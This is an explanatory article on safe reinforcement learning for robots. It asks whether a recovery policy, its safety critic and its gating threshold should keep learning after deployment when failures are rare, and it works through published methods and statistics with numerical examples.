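# Should a recovery policy keep learning after deployment when failures are rare?

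## How a recovery policy works, and which parts can be frozen

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step, the controller receives a description of the situation (the state), outputs an action and collects a reward that measures progress on the task. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. To find better actions, the policy has to explore by trying new ones, and on a physical machine some of those attempts break something.

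A recovery policy is a second controller that limits this damage. It takes over when a failure looks likely, steers the machine towards a safer situation and then hands control back to the first controller. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) set out the form that several later systems follow, and tested it on simulated tasks and on a surgical robot. Because the first controller keeps learning while it works, designers have to decide whether the recovery policy should keep learning too.

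### A robot, a fragile object and a wall

A test in *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows all the parts in use. A robot arm has to push a fragile object to a target behind a wall. If the object touches the wall, it counts as broken and a person has to replace it. Li and colleagues ran the task in simulation and on a Franka Emika Panda research arm, with a camera tracking the object and the controller choosing a new movement about five times a second.

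The task policy controls the pushing. It starts from demonstrations of the task, then explores to improve. A tighter path around the end of the wall may save time, so exploration eventually leads the arm to try one, and on some attempts the object clips the wall.

Three more parts, called the safety components, sit between the task policy and the motors. The safety critic is a learned estimate of the probability that a proposed push will later lead to a collision. The gate compares that estimate with a threshold and selects which policy acts. When the estimate is too high, the recovery policy supplies the action, such as pulling the object away from the wall.

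### The safety critic

To train a safety critic, the system labels every time step with c = 1 if a failure has occurred and c = 0 otherwise. Here, c is 1 only when the object touches the wall. A simulator can supply this label directly, but getting it on hardware takes more work. For the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a separate neural network to detect collisions from the arm's motor currents and joint positions.

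The label alone comes too late to be useful, since by the time c is 1 the object has broken. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, pointed out that a simple classifier could learn to predict the label for a single time step, but that a critic meant to prevent failures has to account for later steps as well. They used a recursion, which Thananjeyan and colleagues adopted:

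Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here s is the current state, a the proposed action, and s′ and a′ the state and action that follow. E is the average over everything that might follow, weighted by probability. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later failures count less toward the estimate. The factor (1 − c) ends the calculation at the first failure, which keeps Q between 0 and 1.

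Suppose the task policy is pushing the object straight at the wall, contact is three steps away, and nothing will interrupt the push. With γ = 0.8 the calculation runs backwards from the collision:

| Steps before contact | c | Calculation | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.64 | 0.512 |

The collision is certain in this example, yet the critic's value three steps out is 0.512, because the value combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would come. A push with a 64% chance of hitting the wall on the next step, and no danger after that, also scores 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512. Q is the plain probability of ever failing only when γ = 1, and then all four rows of the table would read 1. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that a larger γ gives earlier warning, but too large a value assigns high risk to so many states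 that safe and unsafe ones become hard to tell apart. They used values from 0.5 to 0.85.

In practice, the critic is a neural network rather than a table, and it is trained on past transitions (state, action, next state, label) stored in a replay buffer. Each training step draws a batch from the buffer, computes the right-hand side of the recursion with a slowly changing copy of the network, and moves the network's output towards the result. A collision enters the data as a single label of 1, and its effect on the critic's estimates spreads back to earlier states over many training steps.

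The average in the recursion also depends on which policy acts next. The same push is more dangerous if a reckless policy follows it than if a careful one does. Srinivasan and colleagues considered training the critic on all the robot's past data, but early data from a random policy would have made even cautious actions look unsafe, because reckless ones followed them. They therefore trained the critic on data from a policy that it was already constraining. Thananjeyan and colleagues likewise estimate risk for the whole system, including recovery. Where recovery usually works, the push in the table should score well below 0.512, and the arm may come closer to the wall before the gate reacts. A change in either policy can therefore make a correct estimate wrong, even if the robot and the wall stay the same.

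Li and colleagues compute a similar quantity differently. Their critic is a world model, a learned simulator that runs the task policy for a limited number of steps and adds up the discounted failures it predicts. If a collision is certain to happen in three steps and γ = 0.8, that sum is again 0.512.

### The gate and the recovery policy

The switching rule takes two lines:

- If Q(s, a_task) ≤ ε, run a_task, the task policy's action.
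- If Q(s, a_task) > ε, run a_rec, the recovery policy's action.

*MESA* (2021), which reuses the rule, describes ε as a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets to express acceptable risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3 for a simple navigation task. At those settings, the straight push has an estimate of 0.512, so the gate blocks it and the recovery policy's action runs instead. If the task policy had proposed sliding the object parallel to the wall from the same position, with an estimate of, say, 0.1, that action would have run. The straight push would also run if it had only a 50% chance of ending in contact after three steps, because its estimate would then be 0.256.

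Together, γ and ε determine how early the gate reacts. With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, if a collision is certain, the gate trips five steps ahead (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) but not six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). At five decisions a second, that leaves one second to act. Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.15 for a maze, which gives two steps.

Raising the threshold ε lets the agent reach its goal faster but at greater risk. Srinivasan and colleagues showed this in a simulated world where the direct route to the goal was a narrow bridge between two lava pits. With ε at 0.05 the agent took the long way around, and with ε at 0.2 it crossed the bridge, even though random noise disturbed its movements.

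The rule tests only the task policy's action. Nothing tests the recovery action before it runs, so the system depends heavily on how good the recovery policy is. Designers have trained this policy in different ways. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained theirs to choose actions with a low Q. Li and colleagues began by imitating demonstrations of escapes from near-failure. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which works with simulated walking robots, removes the reward for moving forward and keeps the reward for staying upright near a normal pose. It also reports that, for one of those robots, the score a recovery policy earned in its own training did not predict how well it worked in the full system. How often the policy rescued the robot from the states in which the gate would actually hand over was a better predictor.

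The same rule returns control to the task policy. The task policy proposes an action at each step, and the first action to score below ε runs. When scores are near the threshold, control can switch rapidly back and forth. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists three requirements for a safe switch: a region from which there are grounds to believe recovery is possible, enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays, and rules for returning control without excessive switching.

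Control engineers call this structure a safety filter. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides it into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme, which correspond to the critic, the recovery policy and the gate. A safety filter can be proved to keep the system safe if the system starts in a set of states where the fallback policy can keep it indefinitely, and if the monitor rejects every action that would leave that set. A critic and a recovery policy learned from finite data offer no such proof. Shithil and Liu (2026) acknowledge this in *SEVI* about their own system, which protects a robot arm while it learns to insert a USB plug.

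### What can be frozen

Most of these systems learn in two phases. In the offline phase, they train on previously collected data that includes examples of failures. In the online phase, the robot acts and the task policy learns from its own experience. A component is frozen if it does not change during the online phase. A designer can update or freeze the critic, the recovery policy, the threshold and the stored data independently, so whether to keep adapting is four separate decisions.

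Updating the critic changes which actions the gate blocks. Thananjeyan and colleagues update theirs after every time step, whereas Li and colleagues keep their world model fixed. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a safety layer that can adapt alongside the policy, but their published procedure for learning a new task updates only the policy, not the critic.

Updating the recovery policy changes what happens after the gate has acted, but the choice to update it is not fully independent of the critic. If the recovery policy learned to minimise the critic's output and the critic later changes, a frozen recovery policy remains optimised for the old critic. A better or worse recovery policy also changes the risk that the critic should estimate.

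The threshold, ε, is a single number that can be changed without any training. However, lowering it makes the gate stricter everywhere, not just at the troublesome corner of the wall. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned it during pre-training because they considered it unsafe to tune during the real task. Shithil and Liu calibrated theirs once, on 50 successful and 50 failed runs, and then kept it fixed.

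The stored data can change while every network stays frozen. For example, a team might log new collisions for later training. Recovery RL instead adds each executed transition to the offline data and immediately trains on the mixture. A full buffer usually drops its oldest entries, which may include deliberately collected failures.

Each of these updates can happen continuously, in rounds or never. In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) counted how often a learning system changes the policy that collects its data. A standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, did so half a million to a million times on common simulated benchmarks. Their method needed five to ten changes, with a large batch of data collected between them. Purely offline learning allows no changes. They wanted few changes because safety methods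 built on neural networks often lack guarantees, so someone must validate each new policy before it runs. The same reasoning applies to the safety components, since any update to them creates a combined controller that nobody has tested. *Recova* (2026), a system for two-armed robots, trains its task and recovery policies in rounds, each starting from the previous version as more data arrive.

The choice of schedule affects the task policy too. When the gate replaces a push, the recovery policy determines how the object moves, so the safety components are part of the task policy's environment. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that this environment stays fixed only if the safety components stop changing after pre-training. Otherwise the task policy has to learn in a changing environment, where the theory is much less settled.

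### Two meanings of deployment

Whether a component should learn after deployment depends on what "deployment" means, and researchers use the word loosely. Matsushima and colleagues count every change of the data-collecting policy as a deployment. The "deployed" recovery policy in *SafeExplorer* is a saved version running in a simulator. Li and colleagues use the word for training sessions of 50 episodes on the Franka arm, where an episode is one attempt at the task. Shithil and Liu trained each method in three sessions of three hours. In most of these studies, deployment is an online learning phase in a laboratory.

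In the laboratory, a failure ends the episode, and somebody resets the scene or swaps the object. The experimenters have decided beforehand what counts as a failure and arranged to have it labeled. But a deployed robot in a customer's warehouse may break something without recording it, and no one may be there to reset anything. It works for months or years, during which parts wear and the goods change. One bad update would reach every copy of the robot, and there may be thousands.

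Failures are also far more common in the laboratory, because the task policy explores on purpose. Even with its protection switched on, Shithil and Liu's robot had about 15 unsafe events per three-hour session, which no buyer would accept. A manufacturer could stop the task policy from exploring before sale, or freeze it altogether. The safety components would then have one less reason to go out of date, but even fewer failures to learn from.

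### The dilemma

Any update to the safety components has to rely on the failures since the last one, and the better the recovery policy works, the fewer there are. Training on a handful of collisions, perhaps all at one corner of the wall, can change a network's output in situations nobody has checked, and can cause a regression, where the new version fails in a case the old one handled correctly. Li and colleagues froze their recovery policy because failure data were scarce. But a frozen component depends on its old data still being applicable. Srinivasan and colleagues assume in their safety proof that the pre-training data cover every state and action that comes up later. A task policy that keeps learning will find paths around the wall that are not in those data, and someone may put a heavier object on the table. The frozen critic will still output a number between 0 and 1, and the gate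 will still compare it with ε, even if the training data contained nothing similar.

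## What a safety critic can learn from a few failures

Suppose the Franka arm pushes its object around the wall for 50 episodes, the length of one of Li and colleagues' sessions, and never touches the wall. If every episode has the same probability p of failure, the chance of 50 clean episodes is (1 − p)^50, which is 5% when p is about 5.8%. Fifty clean episodes therefore rule out failure rates above 5.8% with 95% confidence, but they don't rule out lower rates. A robot that fails in one episode out of 20 would still complete 50 clean episodes about 8% of the time.

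Lowering the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate to 1% takes 299 episodes without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. These figures apply to the system as a whole. Testing the safety critic is harder, because we can check whether it detects failures only when failures occur.

### How many failures a test needs

Suppose a team keeps ten recorded failures out of the training data and runs the critic on the moments before each one, and nine score above the threshold. The measured catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 99.7%. A critic with a true catch rate at the low end would catch nine or more of the ten in only 2.5% of such tests, and one at the high end would catch nine or fewer in only 2.5%. The critic may therefore miss almost no failures or nearly half of them.

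Ten failures are just as weak a test of an update. Suppose the old critic caught seven of the ten, and the new one catches the same seven plus two more. If the update was as likely to break a case as to fix one, both changes would be improvements a quarter of the time. A small test can also miss regressions. If an update breaks one in ten of the cases the old critic handled, a test on ten such cases would show no regression 35% of the time.

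A different kind of guarantee requires fewer examples. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) adapts a statistical method to warning systems for cars and robots. To apply it to a safety critic, a team would collect n failures that the critic has not trained on, note the score the critic gave before each one, and set the threshold just below the lowest score. The gate would then miss the next failure only if that failure scored lower than all n. If the old failures and the new one come from the same source, in no particular order, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have the lowest score. The chance of a miss is therefore 1/(n + 1), and getting it down to 5% takes 19 failures.

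The inequality in Luo and colleagues' proof is slightly looser and requires more than 19 failures. They recommend about 30, to keep false alarms low. They also proved that with n failures to learn from, any rule that uses only the ranking of the scores and is guaranteed to miss at most 5% of failures must raise a false alarm in at least 1 − 0.05(n + 1) of safe situations.

| Failures available (n) | Chance of missing the next one, with the threshold just below the lowest score | Minimum false-alarm rate if the rule must miss at most 5% |
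|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 45% |
| 19 | 5% | none |
| 30 | 3.2% | none |

Luo and colleagues used 50 to 70 unsafe examples to set the alarm threshold for recordings of real driving from Boston and Singapore. The share of missed dangers stayed within one or two percentage points of their target, with false alarms well below 1%. On a dataset of simulated robot grasps with a 5% target, the system missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of good grasps. When they replaced the grasp score with random numbers, the share of missed failures stayed within the guarantee, but the system raised false alarms on 90 to 95% of good grasps. So a valid guarantee is no evidence that the critic has learned anything, because a low enough threshold can make up for the critic's faults.

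The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 failures the team might have collected. An unlucky set makes the threshold too high, and there is a one in twenty chance that the threshold will miss more than 14.6% of future failures. To be 95% confident that a particular threshold misses no more than 5%, a team needs 59 failures. Luo and colleagues point out that their guarantee suits an individual driver, who will probably never have more than one collision, better than a company with a large fleet, where misses could come in clusters. A manufacturer that ships the same threshold in every robot is in the same position as the fleet company.

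All of this assumes that old and new failures come from the same source, which may stop being true once the task policy learns new paths around the wall. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a fresh set when conditions change, since the set is small. Collecting it would take about four hours at the failure rate of Shithil and Liu's robot. A product that fails once in a thousand episodes would need 19,000 episodes, and the task policy might have changed again by then.

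### Fitting the wrong pattern

A safety critic trained on only a few failures can learn to rely on details that those failures share by chance. Suppose its input includes 20 details unrelated to collisions, such as whether a lamp is on or a box has a label, each equally likely to be true or false. After three collisions, about five of those details will have been the same every time. The critic could then learn to flag only situations that match on all five. It would catch every recorded collision and raise a false alarm in about 3% of safe situations, which looks like a good result. But it would also catch only about 3% of future collisions, because the five details are unrelated to them. After ten collisions, the expected number of such coincidences falls to 0.04.

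A critic can also fit a pattern that is too broad. Because all three collisions happened near the wall, the critic may give a high risk score to every position near the wall, including those the object has to pass through to reach the target.

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, showed an extreme case of over-caution in Island Navigation, a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal and stepping into water ends the episode with a penalty. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. After some early penalties, it gave low values to every action in every state and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the 100-step limit. When the researchers added each square's distance from the water to the input, the same algorithm gave low values only to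 the risky squares and learned the best route. This agent had no separate safety critic, so the over-caution was in its reward estimates, but a gate with high risk scores for every action would also keep a robot from making progress.

It is also harder to notice when the critic is too cautious than when it is too permissive. A critic that is too permissive lets the robot break an object, which adds a new failure to the buffer. But if the critic is too cautious, the gate blocks a harmless push and the recovery policy pulls the object back, so the robot never collects the data that online updates would need to correct the mistake.

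### How avoiding failures leads to forgetting them

A good gate and recovery policy also leave fewer failures to learn from. Suppose the task policy on its own would hit the wall in 100 of 1,000 episodes. Preventing 90% of these collisions leaves ten to learn from, and preventing 99% leaves one. The remaining failures are also a poor sample of what the task policy would do without protection, because they are the ones that the critic missed or the recovery policy couldn't prevent. Luo and colleagues define an unsafe situation by what would happen if nobody took corrective action, but nobody observes that outcome once a recovery policy acts on every warning. They left the question of how a warning system affects its own data for future work.

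The old failures may still be in the replay buffer, but they make up less and less of it. If ten of 10,000 transitions are collisions, roughly one in four random training batches of 256 contains a collision. With ten in a million, it's one in 390. Recovery RL's mixed buffer can be diluted this way. Each update also changes weights that affect many of the network's outputs, so training on thousands of safe pushes can undo what the network learned from a few collisions.

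Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed that this can become a cycle in which the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, stops experiencing it, forgets it, and repeats it. They demonstrated the effect with a toy problem called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and moves left or right by 0.01 at each step, plus some random noise. The reward equals the position, so it is highest at the right end, but going past either end is fatal. A simple solution is to go right below some point and left above it. A DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right, and the player went over the edge again.

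Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second neural network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the last few states before it (as many as the fear radius) go into a danger buffer, and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe buffer. Half of every training batch for the fear model comes from each buffer. The danger buffer never drops anything, which is affordable because catastrophes are rare. The agent then learns its estimate of future reward from this target:

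target = r + max Q_task(s′, a′) − λ F(s′)

Here r is the reward, Q_task is the estimated future reward (not the risk estimate from the previous section), max takes the highest value over next actions, and F(s′) is the fear model's output for the next state. The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. The method has no gate or recovery policy, so the penalty only lowers the estimated value of actions that lead to dangerous states.

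On Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. The choice of radius mattered more on Cart-Pole, a standard problem where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The plain DQN eventually failed at a constant rate. With intrinsic fear and a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps, and others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning for exactly the five moves before each failure, when it was already too late to save the pole. In the good runs, it often gave intermediate values between 0.1 and 0.5. When Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20, the agents did far better than the plain DQN. A recovery policy would have the same problem if its critic learned to recognize only the last moments before each failure.

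Results were more mixed on three Atari games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three. It also reduced lives lost in Asteroids, but not in Seaquest, where Lipton and colleagues suspected the agent was trading lives for points.

Lipton and colleagues tried sampling past catastrophic states more often when training the DQN, but found no improvement. They concluded that the agent needs a notion of a danger zone leading up to a catastrophe.

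A recovery system could borrow the idea of letting the critic keep learning while old failures stay permanently in its training data. This has two drawbacks. First, after three catastrophes with a fear radius of 5, the danger buffer holds only 15 states, so each appears about once in every balanced batch of 32. This repetition makes it easier for the model to fit the accidental details of those three events. Second, the balanced batches distort the probabilities. If a state is equally typical of both buffers, the fear model can be expected to output 0.5, even if only one such state in a thousand leads to a catastrophe. This does little harm when the output is used as a penalty, which the designer scales anyway, but a gate that compares the output with a threshold would need a new threshold.

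### Discarding the offline data

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied forgetting when a system switches from offline to online training. They trained agents on stored data for simulated kitchen tasks, then continued training them on new experience alone. On one task, two of the three algorithms they tested dropped to a success rate of nearly 0% and never recovered. The third recovered but did not exceed its starting success rate.

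They then varied how much of each training batch came from the offline data, from none to 25%. The less offline data they included, the more the network's error on the old data grew. Its error on the new data stayed small in every case. A team therefore can't tell from a safety critic's low error on recent experience whether the critic still recognises old failures. The team has to keep some of those failures and test the critic on them after each update.

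As a fix, Zhou and colleagues propose letting the frozen, pretrained policy act for 5,000 steps and putting those steps in the new buffer before updating begins. With this warm-up, their agents learned faster than agents that kept the offline data. But they measured task success. A warm-up with a good recovery policy would fill the buffer with mostly safe behaviour, which would not replace the lost failures.

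Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, found a related problem in the policy. In the systems they studied, a behaviour model learns to imitate the actions in the offline data, and a critic uses reward to decide which of the model's actions are worth taking. If the model keeps imitating after the offline data are gone, it copies the agent's own recent actions. Useful actions that the agent hasn't tried lately disappear from its proposals, and the critic can no longer learn about them. The researchers froze the behaviour model and let the critic go on learning. They also tried freezing it later, over a million online steps:

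| Online steps before freezing | Success, moving cubes | Success, four-legged robot with a ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| never frozen | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The middle rows are noisy, with three runs per task, but freezing immediately was clearly best on both tasks. Adding 25,000 steps from the pretrained agent at the start prevented the worst collapse, but the results were still worse than with immediate freezing.

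This experiment is the closest of these to pairing a frozen recovery policy with a critic that keeps learning, but its result depended on the behaviour model. When Islam and colleagues used a simpler one that centres on a single action in each state, freezing did not help and performance fell to zero. A frozen recovery policy that offers only one escape from each situation would also leave an updated critic with no alternatives to choose from. These agents could fail and try again, whereas a recovery policy often gets only one chance.

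### Overestimating risk on purpose

If a critic has seen too few failures to be accurate, a designer can at least choose the direction of its errors. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate risk for actions that the data do not cover well. The critic keeps learning online, and each update minimises this quantity:

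α (E_data[Q(s,a)] − E_policy[Q(s,a)]) + ½ E_data[(Q(s,a) − y)²]

The last part is ordinary training, which moves Q towards y, the right-hand side of the recursion in the previous section. The new part, multiplied by α, lowers Q for actions in the data and raises it for actions the task policy would choose now. These two effects cancel if the policy chooses the same actions as before, but if it has started to prefer a new action, the estimated risk of that action goes up.

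In a simple case with a separate entry for each action, minimising this expression gives

Q(s,a) = y + α (π/d − 1)

where π is the probability that the task policy proposes the action and d is the action's share of the data in that state. Suppose α is 0.05 and y is 0.1 for both a tight path around the wall and a wide one. The task policy now proposes the tight path 40% of the time, but it makes up only 10% of the data, so its estimate rises to 0.1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.25. For the wide path the two shares are the other way round, and its estimate falls to about 0.06. A gate with a threshold of 0.2 would block the tight path, although nobody has recorded a collision on it.

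This system has no separate recovery policy. When an action scores above the threshold, the system draws another from the task policy, up to 100 times. If none passes, it still runs the one with the lowest score. During training, the threshold becomes stricter when the last round of episodes had more failures. The system also limits how much the task policy can change in one update, so that the critic's data don't go out of date too quickly.

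Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the chance of failure in an episode after each policy update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ e/(1 − γ)²

χ is the failure rate that the designer is willing to accept. ζ is the error from estimating the current failure rate on a limited number of episodes. Δ is the average overestimate of risk, and because it carries a minus sign, more caution lowers the bound. In the last term, δ limits the size of each policy update, and e measures how much the estimated risk can change as a result.

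Each of these quantities affects the bound in the expected direction, but the bound can be too loose to use. Suppose γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which are common values for this type of algorithm, and e = 2, the worst case the proof allows. The critic would then have to overestimate risk by about 28 for the last two terms to cancel, even though risk cannot exceed 1. Rare failures also make ζ a problem. With χ = 0.03, the limit in the experiments, it takes 99 episodes without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is within the limit.

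A second theorem bounds the total number of failures. If the designer tightens χ in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of training rounds so far, the bound grows with the square root of the amount of experience, so four times as much experience only doubles the bound.

The tests covered five simulated tasks: two in which an agent had to avoid traps, two in which a robot arm pushed a block, and one in which a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. Two of the earlier methods also got close to zero failures eventually, but took longer.

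A stricter limit χ led to fewer failures but slower learning of the task. Even with χ = 0 there were quite a few failures at first, because a new critic makes errors that α doesn't correct. The failure rate took about 500 episodes to fall below the chosen limit. Making α very large wouldn't solve this. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that if the critic overestimates risk too much, no action passes the gate and the robot stops, so after 100 failed attempts to find an action that passed, they ran the least risky one. Milder overestimation can also persist, because a blocked action adds no data that could lower its risk estimate.

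Zhou and colleagues' results with conservative Q-learning give another reason for care. This algorithm, which deliberately underestimates reward for unfamiliar actions, was one of the two that failed to recover on the kitchen task. Online, it used its own pessimistic estimates as training targets, which made the next estimates more pessimistic. Bharadhwaj's training term is a reversed version of one from conservative Q-learning, so a conservative safety critic that lost its offline data could overestimate risk more and more in the same way, though Zhou and colleagues did not test one.

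Mani and colleagues criticise conservative safety critics more directly. They argue that filtering out risky actions restricts exploration, and that a single number describes danger too coarsely. A collision that is certain but a few steps away can get the same score as one that is only possible on the next step. They propose a model that estimates how likely a failure is in one step, in two steps, and so on. The task policy receives these estimates as an extra input and learns how to use them. A designer who prefers to keep a gate that filters actions can have it measure its own uncertainty, as Shithil and Liu did in SEVI.

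Mani and colleagues added their model to several existing algorithms and report fewer failures and faster learning on four simulated tasks. For algorithms that learn only from recent experience, they gave the model a separate buffer and dropped samples from older policies, because the number of steps to a failure depends on how the agent behaves. Lipton and colleagues instead kept every danger state. Dropping old failures avoids training on outdated labels, but the model may forget what it learned from them. Mani and colleagues also trained the model on a task where the agent presses buttons in order, froze it, and used it on a task where the agent must reach a goal among hazards. They report that what the model had learned about safety transferred well, though both tasks came from the same simulator.

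## Recovery RL: updating the safety components at every step

In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues first trained the safety critic and the recovery policy on failures they caused deliberately, then kept updating both while the task policy learned. They also compared the system directly with a version without these online updates, but on only one task.

In that task, Object Extraction, a simulated gripper has to grasp and lift a red block that stands among other blocks. The episode ends in failure if any block tilts by 15 degrees or more. The reward is −1 for every step until the red block is in the air, which favours grasping it directly. The system eventually finds the safer solution, which is to nudge the red block away from its neighbours before grasping it.

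### Training on deliberate failures

To collect the offline data, Thananjeyan and colleagues wrote a simple controller that moved the gripper towards the red block. Once the gripper got close, they added random noise to its movements, so it sometimes knocked something over. This gave them 20,000 transitions, 363 of them failures. For the navigation tasks, they repeatedly drove the agent into the nearest obstacle.

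These data only have to show how to fail, not how to do the task. In the first version of the paper, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a person could tip a glass over gently, so that the robot doesn't have to learn the same thing by knocking it off the table. Both accidents are labeled 1, but a critic trained on gentle accidents has data only on slow movements, so its estimates for fast movements are extrapolations.

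The critic trains on the offline data for 10,000 steps. It consists of two networks, and the system uses the higher of their risk estimates to deliberately overestimate risk slightly.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery policy. One is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest Q in each state. The other is a planner with a learned model of how the gripper and the blocks move. Before each action, the planner simulates hundreds of action sequences, each 15 steps long on this task, and picks the one with the lowest total Q. The planner did much better on Object Extraction. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes up for errors in the critic's Q estimates. If the critic wrongly gives one action a low Q, the network will choose it, whereas the planner also counts the Q values of the states that follow.

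The two kinds also need different data. The planner's movement model learns from every transition, so it gets plenty of new data even when failures are rare. Both kinds depend on the critic, which still needs failures to learn from.

In the online phase, each time step goes as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action, and the gate runs either that action or the recovery policy's.
2. The system stores the result twice, once in a buffer for the task policy and once in a buffer for the safety components, which already contains the offline data.
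3. The task policy trains on a batch from its own buffer.
4. The critic trains on 1,000 transitions from the safety buffer, and the recovery network, if there is one, trains on the same batch. The planner updates its movement model only at the end of each episode.

### Relabelling the task policy's actions

The two buffers record different actions for the same event. Suppose the task policy proposes closing the gripper immediately, the gate blocks this, and the recovery policy moves the gripper back. The safety buffer records that the gripper moved back and nothing fell. The task buffer records that the task policy chose to close the gripper, that the gripper ended up further away, and that the reward was −1.

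The second record correctly describes what happens when the task policy proposes closing the gripper, even though closing the gripper doesn't physically move it backwards. If the task buffer contained the executed action instead, the task policy would learn what moving back leads to, but not what happens when it proposes closing the gripper. It could keep making the same proposal, and the gate would keep blocking it. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the system without relabelling and found that it rarely completed the task.

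The Recovery RL project page shows the effect in a maze. Early in training, the task policy heads straight for the goal and the recovery policy keeps pulling the agent back from the walls, so the agent bounces back and forth. Later the agent reaches the goal with occasional interventions, and by the end it needs almost none. The recovery policy therefore gets most of its online practice early in training. If the task policy later leads the agent into a new kind of danger, the recent data will contain few examples of recovery.

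### With and without online updates

Thananjeyan and colleagues then removed other parts of the system, one at a time. Removing offline training of the critic and the recovery policy made performance on Object Extraction much worse. Removing online updates also reduced performance, but by much less. The system still performed well when they cut the offline data from 20,000 transitions to 1,000, but performance dropped sharply below that.

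If the 1,000 transitions had the same mix as the full set, they contained about 18 failures. That is very few for training a neural network, which suggests that the danger in this task is easy to recognise. But the system in this test kept learning online, so a frozen critic might need more.

The main measure of performance in the paper is a ratio:

(successes + 1) / (failures + 1)

A run with 400 successes and three failures and a run with 200 successes and one failure both score about 100. A lower ratio after freezing could therefore mean more toppled blocks or fewer lifted ones. The ratio is also very sensitive when failures are rare. With 400 successes, a single failure cuts it from 401 to about 200. In the first version of the paper, with three runs per method, Thananjeyan and colleagues reported that Recovery RL was 2 to 80 times better than the next best method in simulation. In the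 revised version, with ten runs per method, the range was 2 to 20, but the ablation results kept the same order.

Object Extraction is a favourable case for freezing. The controller that collected the offline data reached for the same red block as the task policy, so the critic had already been trained on the approach that matters most. The gripper, the blocks and the definition of failure stayed the same, and only the task policy changed. The version with online updates still did better, which is some evidence that updates can help even when the old data fit the task well. The experiment can't show how much worse a frozen critic would perform if the blocks became heavier or the gripper wore out. It also can't show which component needed the updates, because Thananjeyan and colleagues froze the critic and the recovery policy together.

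### Which component failed

Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was in control when each failure happened, which helps with that last question. The table shows the result next to the amount of offline data. It leaves out two simple navigation tasks, where failures almost never happened.

| Task | Failures in the offline data | Recovery network in control at failure | Planner in control at failure |
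|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,163 of 10,000 | 83% | 86% |
| Object Extraction | 363 of 20,000 | 95% | 98% |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 896 of 20,000 | 55% | 27% |
| Maze from images | 3,466 of 20,000 | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot from images | 649 of 6,000 | 0% | not tested |

In nearly every Object Extraction failure, the critic detected the danger and the recovery policy took over but couldn't prevent the failure. Training the critic to detect more dangers would have helped with at most 5% of the failures. Preventing the rest would have required better recovery actions or an earlier warning. The table doesn't show which, because Thananjeyan and colleagues attributed a failure to the recovery policy even if the critic detected the danger too late.

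A team with a simulator could tell whether the recovery policy or the gate is at fault by returning to the state where the recovery policy took over and trying other actions. If some sequence of actions keeps the blocks upright, the recovery policy needs more training. If none does, the gate has to trip earlier, and lowering its threshold ε may be enough. With the planner's settings on this task (γ = 0.85 and ε = 0.35), the gate trips six steps before a certain failure. Lowering ε to 0.25 would make that eight steps but cause more interventions elsewhere. Thananjeyan and colleagues add that when recovery is hard to learn, the gate could be used to alert a human supervisor.

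On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a collision happened. The threshold was only 0.05, so the critic must have scored every move that ended in a collision at 0.05 or less. More training for the recovery policy would not have prevented these collisions, because the gate did not activate it for those moves. A designer could reasonably freeze the recovery policy here and keep updating the critic.

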